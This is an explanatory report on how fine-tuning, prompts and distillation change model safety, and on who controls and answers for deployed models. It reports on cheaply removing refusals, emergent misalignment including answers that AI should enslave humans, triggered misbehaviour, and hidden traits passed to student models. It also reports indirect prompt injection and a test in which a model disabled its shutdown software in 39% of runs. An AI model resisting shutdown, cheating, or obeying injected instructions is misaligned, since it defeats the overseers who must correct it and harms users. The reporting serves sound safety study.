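| Alpaca's training data | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly, another set of everyday instructions | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals and cost less than $0.20. The last two rows matter more to ordinary customers, because they show the results of training only once on harmless examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. The tax firm's old letters all answer the client's question, so a model trained on them might become more willing to answer a client who asks how to hide income.

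With Llama, larger learning rates and smaller batch sizes also generally led to more harmful answers. OpenAI learned of these results before publication and may have changed its safeguards since, so the figures are from 2023 and can't be assumed to apply to current services.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

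A later paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Some answers gave dangerous advice, and others declared that AI should enslave humans. The main test had only eight questions, and the researchers caution that it may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

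They also trained three kinds of comparison model:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not show the same broad misalignment.
- Models trained on the same flawed code, but with users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class, did not become broadly misaligned either.

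The last result suggests that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Writing flawed code for a security class is helpful, but passing it to an unsuspecting user is not. One explanation is that models have internal features that contribute to many kinds of bad behaviour, so training that strengthens such a feature for code also affects other answers. Betley and colleagues cite work that found one such feature, a "toxic persona".

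A model with no safety training also became misaligned when trained on flawed code, so damage to safety training cannot fully explain the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on flawed code still usually refused openly harmful requests, so testing only for refusals could miss the misalignment.

The effect also depends on what the model is asked to do. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful answers in medicine, finance or sport, with a separate dataset for each task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Misalignment spread more to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. A model trained on bad financial advice would therefore be more likely to give bad medical advice than to write a bad summary of a financial document.

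Stopping training early doesn't look like a reliable remedy, because in Betley and colleagues' experiments the misalignment and the coding skill did not appear at clearly separate stages. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less misalignment. Further training on good examples worked much better. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, most sets of good answers brought misalignment close to zero, even when they covered a different task from the harmful ones.

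Mixing good examples into the original training file can also prevent the effect. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. A few old letters with the wrong ceiling are therefore unlikely to make the tax firm's model broadly misaligned.

### What the provider can check

A provider can screen the training file, test the tuned model before the customer uses it, and monitor its requests and answers afterwards.

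Screening depends on the accuracy of the tool. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful training answers through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged only 21. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a marking scheme, flagged all 100. Researchers have also evaded screening, and even a perfect detector of harmful text would miss the harmless examples that eroded refusals. Screening requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which for the tax firm includes its clients' affairs. A strict filter might also reject legitimate letters about tax fraud.

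Testing the tuned model can catch damage from any kind of training data, but it easily misses rare failures. If a model follows 1% of harmful instructions, a test with 330 independent harmful instructions has a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. If it follows 0.1%, the chance is 28%. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when the test questions resembled the training examples in format, so a standard test may understate the problem. They also trained models that became misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the request, which an ordinary test would probably not include.

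Monitoring can continue after a model has passed its tests, and classifiers on the provider's servers can check a tuned model's answers as well as the original's. But monitoring requires the provider to process the customer's live requests, and each false alarm may block a legitimate letter.

### When only the context changes

A new prompt leaves the safety training in the weights intact, but it can still change how the model behaves. Qi and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with fine-tuning. They used a different system prompt with each kind of training data. Under four of these prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer between 0% and 5.5% of the time before fine-tuning. One of the four told the model always to carry out users' instructions. With that prompt, the rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

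Context had a larger effect in a recent test of an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through its public API. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned of an imminent shutdown, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in normal use.

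Documents that a customer adds to the context can also contain harmful instructions, an attack researchers call indirect prompt injection. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares four models on agent tasks. The models fully refused 58% to 72% of 194 direct malicious requests, but only 2.5% to 22.5% of 40 tasks with indirect injections. The two sets contained different tasks, so the gap may not be due to the injection alone. The tax firm still has reason to be careful about which documents its software retrieves, especially those from clients.

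The experiments on GEPA and trained advisors mainly measured how well models did their tasks, so they don't show whether the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. The nearest exception is GEPA's higher scores on PUPA, the test of protecting private data. An optimiser rewarded only for complete answers might add a rule such as "always answer every question fully", and the firm's 40 ordinary test cases would not show how the model treats a client who wants to hide income. The firm should add requests that the model ought to refuse and include them in the score.

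### Do safeguards carry over to a student model?

In its February statement on the distillation campaigns, Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, but it gave no measurements. The argument is plausible, because a distiller who collects answers about programming and mathematics will collect few refusals, and the answers don't include the classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers. But the student model's developer can do its own safety training.

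Tests of models from three of the accused companies, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, give mixed results. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting to develop exploits.

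GLM-5.2 refused 71.6% of the direct malicious requests in *K2-Horizon*, Kimi K3 refused 69.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused 58.8%. These models clearly have some safeguards. Earlier models had weaker ones, at least under attack. In 2025, NIST tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common technique for getting around refusals, and the model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

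None of these comparisons shows what distillation did to the safeguards, because a model's refusals also depend on its original training data and on any safety training its developer added. CAISI also tested the American models with their providers' extra safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so the gap may partly reflect those safeguards. CAISI points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, which makes its results a lower limit on possible misuse.

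Developers could help by publishing more of their own tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies. The companies may have run other tests privately.

### Can a student pick up hidden traits?

A student model can also learn a trait that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment went as follows:

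1. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers.
2. They kept only the numbers, with no mention of owls.
3. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the sequences.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

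A simplified example shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose raising one weight in a model makes both "owl" and the number 87 more likely. A teacher that says "owl" more often because this weight was raised will also write 87 slightly more often. A student with the same starting weights can learn to match the teacher's numbers by raising the same weight, which also makes it more likely to say "owl". In a different model, 87 and "owl" may depend on different weights, so learning to write 87 more often need not make "owl" more likely.

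Later tests generally found little or no transfer of this kind between different models:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in a few percent.
- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models and counted the students that named the animal more readily than any student in a control group. With identical starting models, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between two different designs, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.
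- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it depended heavily on the standing instructions. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training but 12.9% with none. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not always necessary.

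More complex traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number sequences from a version of itself that they had steered to cheat at chess. After training, the model tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. They got this result by training on the steered version's token probabilities, which many closed models don't return.

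A model trained on ordinary text can also pick up traits from the model that wrote it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model acquired another model's preference for an animal by training on its faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicted that preference. Checking the content of training data is therefore not enough, and the paper suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model.

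Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to the tax firm's situation because their students had different base models from their teachers. Tang and Yen made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal and one less willing. Both teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and only correct answers were kept. Students trained on these answers then chose between pursuing a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often they avoided the risk.

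| Student | Teacher that accepts harm | Teacher that avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

With two versions of a Mistral model as teachers, the effect was weaker, and Granite showed little difference. Tests of refusals showed no consistent pattern, but the teachers barely differed in their refusals, so this doesn't settle whether refusals carry over. Much of the effect came from the about 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite.

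If the tax firm distils a closed model into a student from another family, the teacher's general attitude to risk may carry over, but a hidden trait such as a liking for owls is a minor concern. The firm is most exposed to subliminal learning when it pays a provider to train a model on text from that same model, because teacher and student then share their starting weights. This does no harm if the teacher had no unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that, in its tests, identified and blocked hidden traits without reducing task performance.

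### Adding safety from outside

Customers and other outsiders can also use these methods to make a model safer. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of safe behaviour to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 safe examples to the Alpaca data reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. A provider could add such examples to every customer's training file.

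Distillation can also pass on a teacher model's caution. Tang and Yen's student models avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B than before any distillation, but they also became less likely to act when only property was at risk. Preference training after distillation made the students avoid harm more often, while ordinary training on safe answers made them avoid it less often.

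The easiest safeguard for the tax firm to add is a written rule, such as one telling the model to refuse to help hide income and to pass the request to a partner. Fangcun's shutdown test suggests that an explicit instruction can make a large difference, but the model still disabled the software in 2% of cases, so the firm should also have a filter or a person check the finished letters.

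## Who can change a deployed model, and who answers for the result?

A letter from the tax firm depends on choices by several parties. The provider trained the model, a cloud company may run it, the firm wrote the instructions, and the client asked the question. The table shows what each kind of party can change.

| Party | What they can change | Whom it affects | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
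| End user | Their own conversation, within limits the product sets | Normally only that user | The user, by starting again |
| Developer with ordinary API access, such as the tax firm | Instructions, documents, output checks, and any small model that works alongside the large one | Everyone who relies on that product | The developer |
| Customer with approved training access | A private version of the model | Everyone who relies on that version | The customer, by returning to the base model while it is still available |
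| Cloud host | The software that runs the model, the precision of the stored weights, and the versions on offer | All of that host's customers | The host |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing in the deployed model, though some may alter a test copy | Nobody, unless the provider acts on the findings | Not applicable |
| Provider | Weights, filters, hidden instructions, prices and retirement dates | Every customer, including those with tuned versions | Only the provider |
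| Holder of open weights | Everything in their own copy, including its refusals | Anyone who uses that copy or receives one | The holder, but nobody can recall copies already passed on |

A provider can change a model for every customer at once, and no customer can reverse the change. Someone who holds open weights can't change the model for everyone else, but if they publish a version with its refusals removed, that version stays in circulation. Arguments about who should hold a model's weights are largely about which of these problems is worse.

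### The case for controlled access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is an early defence of keeping a model's weights on the provider's servers. People who receive a model as a file can copy and alter it. An interface lets customers use the model without receiving the file.

The provider can then decide who uses the model and for what. If it doesn't want the model to diagnose illnesses, for example, it can vet its customers instead of removing medical text from the training data. It also has to stop customers from retraining or copying the model, since either would let them escape those limits.

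Publishing only part of a model is a poor way to control how people use it. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive answers, so they released it without the code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it for anything. Shevlane shared OpenAI's concern that nobody can recall a published model.

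Controlled access can go beyond black-box access. Shevlane suggested that customers could fine-tune a model on the provider's servers if the provider approved each change, and that researchers could submit analysis tools for the provider to run.

### Power and dependence

Shevlane considered the objection that this concentrates power in AI companies and gave three replies:

- Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and a shared platform could apply them to many developers' models.
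- Publishing the weights lets each person use a model freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it.
- Wider availability doesn't necessarily help people with little power. Handcuffs are on general sale, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to make arrests.

Most customers don't have the arrangement described in the first reply. OpenAI, for instance, decided on its own to stop selling fine-tuning. The second reply is correct, but the freedom to use a model is worth a lot to a business. If the tax firm held the weights of GPT-4.1, it could keep using the model after January 14. The third is a reason to doubt that open weights spread power evenly, but open weights could still reduce the power of the few companies that sell access.

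Depending on a model provider is worse when the provider is also a competitor. Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell programming tools of their own. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, Cursor reportedly estimates that a subscriber paying $200 a month for Anthropic's Claude Code can use about $5,000 of computing. Cursor would find it hard to match that price while paying Anthropic for the same models.

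Researchers depend on providers too. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports special access for academics but warns that granting it to only some institutions could entrench existing inequalities. The paper recommends standard procedures for granting access, so that access depends less on each company's choices.

### What outside evaluators can see

A provider that controls access to its model also controls what outsiders can find out about it. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than the model's finished answers, partly because nobody can try every possible input, so an evaluator may miss a failure that appears only after an unusual trigger. With the weights, an evaluator can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, just as fine-tuning uses them to search for better weights. Researchers developed many successful attacks on closed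 models by searching this way on an open-weight model, then trying the attack on the closed one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* agrees that some audits need more than black-box access, but treats that access as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests run on the actual system, can be reused on any kind of model, and are easy to repeat. Knowing a model's weights doesn't replace these tests, because nobody can yet tell from the weights how a large model will behave.

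Black-box access also prevents evaluators from testing the model and its filters separately. Separate tests matter even though users encounter the two together, because a provider can change a filter overnight, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without it. Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal and tax information, ran into this problem in 2026 when it compared its own model with closed ones. Chen, Parker and colleagues explain in *Thomson* that the company left the closed models out of its adversarial safety tests because they probably had unknown safeguards. The company also couldn't rule out that providers were adding hidden instructions or sending requests to a different model.

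Test results can also mislead. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but the test can still miss faults that the evaluator didn't think to ask about.

Asking a model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its stated reasons often don't match how it reached the answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. A black-box evaluator can compare the answers it gives to conservative and liberal users. A white-box evaluator can also train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, there is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers, though the classifier may have been too weak.

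Finished answers are also of little help in repairing a model. Developers can train it on the examples that failed, but this may leave the cause in place. An evaluator who can fine-tune a test copy can check how easily harmful abilities return, which black-box tests miss. This matters for any provider that sells fine-tuning.

Some questions require information that isn't in the weights. With the training data, an evaluator can trace a bias to its source or investigate copyright issues. Records of the developer's own tests help outsiders avoid repeating them and show how the developer responded to problems.

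The main objection to deeper access is that it may leak secrets. Casper and colleagues propose running evaluators' programs on the provider's servers, or having evaluators work at the provider's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Confidentiality and independence rules could follow those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure, since some internal results would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights.

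As of January 2024, companies had publicly given outside evaluators little more than black-box access and summary documents. Published tests from 2026 show that access still varies. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 from its public weights, for example, while Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's model through the public API. Charnock and colleagues were still arguing for wider access that year. Private agreements may allow more, but evaluators can count on full access to the weights only for models that anyone can download.

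### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market under its own name to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act doesn't specify when these duties apply to someone who modifies another company's model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test.

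A modifier becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for other models.

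The modifier's duties normally cover only the modification, such as the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Applied to the methods a customer of a closed model can use, the test gives these results:

- Prompts, playbooks and retrieved documents involve no training, so they don't count.
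- Training an advisor or scorer changes a separate small model, so it doesn't count as a modification of the large one. If the small model began as somebody else's open-weight model, the test could apply to that model instead.
- Fine-tuning through a provider's service may count, but it isn't always clear who made the change. The Commission decides case by case, and an important factor is who controls the weights. With OpenAI's and Microsoft's services, that is not the customer.

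In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. It also notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission still bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

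Customers may also be subject to separate rules on AI systems, which depend on how a company uses a model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a tool that filters and ranks job applicants is high-risk if employers rely mainly on its scores. A firm could therefore take on duties by building such a tool with only a prompt and no training. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as employment to December 2, 2027. Mayer Brown mentions no change to the one-third test.

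The 10²⁵ threshold may be less stable. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that dozens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

### The test applied to Cursor

In March 2026, Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2 and confirmed, after users found traces of it, that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive put the base model's share of the total computing at about a quarter. Cursor's own training therefore used about

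0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times

as much computing as the original, which is nine times the threshold of one third. For Composer 2.5, which came out in May, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share as 85%. That is 5.7 times the original and 17 times the threshold.

By this measure, Cursor is the provider of both models if it offers them in the EU. The executive's figure was approximate, and the Commission doesn't count some computing, such as evaluations, but the figure exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. Cursor could more plausibly argue that a model built for programming isn't general-purpose. The guidelines allow for such exceptions, although a model that generates text and took more than 10²³ operations to train normally counts as general-purpose.

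Cursor's training could also make a model subject to the stricter duties when the original was not. Suppose the original took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below the threshold for systemic risk. Cursor would then have added 1.2 × 10²⁵. The count includes the original's training, so the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

The tax firm is nowhere near these amounts. Suppose it fine-tunes a model that uses 30 billion weights for each token, on 1,000 letters of 500 tokens, with three passes through the file. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token, so this takes

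6 × 30 billion × 1.5 million = 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

which is about 120,000 times below even the lower fixed threshold.

However, the amount of computing used is a poor guide to some kinds of risk. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20, far less than reaching the threshold would cost. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg therefore propose adding a second test, whether the modification creates or increases a risk. This test would catch cheap but dangerous changes, but it would be harder to apply. A customer can calculate the amount of computing in advance but may not know how training will affect the model's behaviour.

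### Who pays for a mistake?

Complying with the AI Act doesn't settle who must compensate people harmed by a model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. In their view, the original provider generally shouldn't be held responsible for risks that come only from how a customer uses the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn about known limitations.

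They recommend that the provider test the base model on standard tasks and the customer test the adapted version in its actual use. Keeping the base model available would also help trace an error. If the tax firm's model gives the old ceiling, the firm can send the same request to the base model without its own documents and instructions. If only the adapted system makes the error, the cause is probably something the firm added. Hacker and Holweg give a similar example, in which a maintenance assistant endangers workers because it looks up outdated manuals.

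The directive mainly covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A client who paid the wrong tax would more likely bring a claim for professional negligence, and the firm would have to answer it even if the model caused the error.

The contract with the provider may settle some of these questions. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, it allowed some uses, banned others and reviewed the rest individually, and it required developers to meet safety standards. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own their content on Tinker and that the company will not train on it. Before it signs, the firm should also look for a clause on who bears the loss from a wrong answer.

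### Companies that train open-weight models

Some companies now train open-weight models themselves to avoid depending on a provider. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters introduced Thomson, a model based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company first tried LoRA, but this made the model worse at other tasks. So the company updated all the weights, first on 200 billion tokens of legal, news and other text, and then on examples and graded tasks.

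The table compares Thomson with its base model and with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. Thomson Reuters ran the tests, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests except adversarial ones | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal tasks | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax tasks | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
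| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Robustness (a safety test) | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |

Chen, Parker and colleagues write that their method almost eliminated forgetting, but Thomson lost four points in coding and more than two in factual accuracy. The large change in political neutrality shows how much whoever holds the weights can alter a model's values. They are also now responsible for the model's safety, as the fall in robustness shows.

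The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff and earlier experiments. Thomson Reuters also had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and several trillion tokens of its own content. Few companies have comparable resources, but others can benefit from its work because it has published the weights of a 35-billion-parameter version. This version scored 82.6 on the tax tasks, compared with 77.3 for its base model. The tax firm could run it but would need its own hardware, safeguards and updates.

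Even Thomson Reuters still uses closed models alongside Thomson, its own LLM. Lorica reports that Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the work in CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for lawyers, which also uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Thomson is the default for reviewing large sets of documents, but LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) notes that a customer's administrators can choose another model for that feature.

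Companies without a research team can get some of the same benefits. Reddit trained a moderation model through Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies partly trained models and the machines to continue training them. C3 AI, a business software company, trained its own model because its programming system doesn't appear in public data. A model given the documentation produced working code only 11% of the time. Frontier models with agents and tools succeeded about 60% of the time, but took around two minutes per answer.

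### American companies and Chinese models

Many of the open-weight models that companies build on are Chinese. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on this practice by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The chairs found that Chinese models are already widely used in the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed models. They concluded that American developers offer nothing comparable at the same price.

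IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The article also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that it would need six months to replace one built into a larger system.

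The chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great public expense. They warn that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's estimate gives some support to the concern about delay.

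The comparison is weaker on control. A Chinese developer can't switch off or alter a copy that runs on Airbnb's servers, and the committees accept that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But the developer could have trained in a hidden behaviour before release, and the chairs warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect such behaviour. Companies also depend on Chinese developers for new versions, which may not stay free. Thomson Reuters has limited that dependence by changing its base model many times.

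The chairs recommend building American alternatives, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation, and working with allies on lasting rules. A record of which models are in use would also help customers, since Cursor's users had to find out for themselves which model Composer 2 came from.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. They therefore don't have to follow a provider's retirement schedule, but if a model fails, they have no contract under which to demand a repair. Cursor, by contrast, used Kimi K2.5 through the American host Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026).
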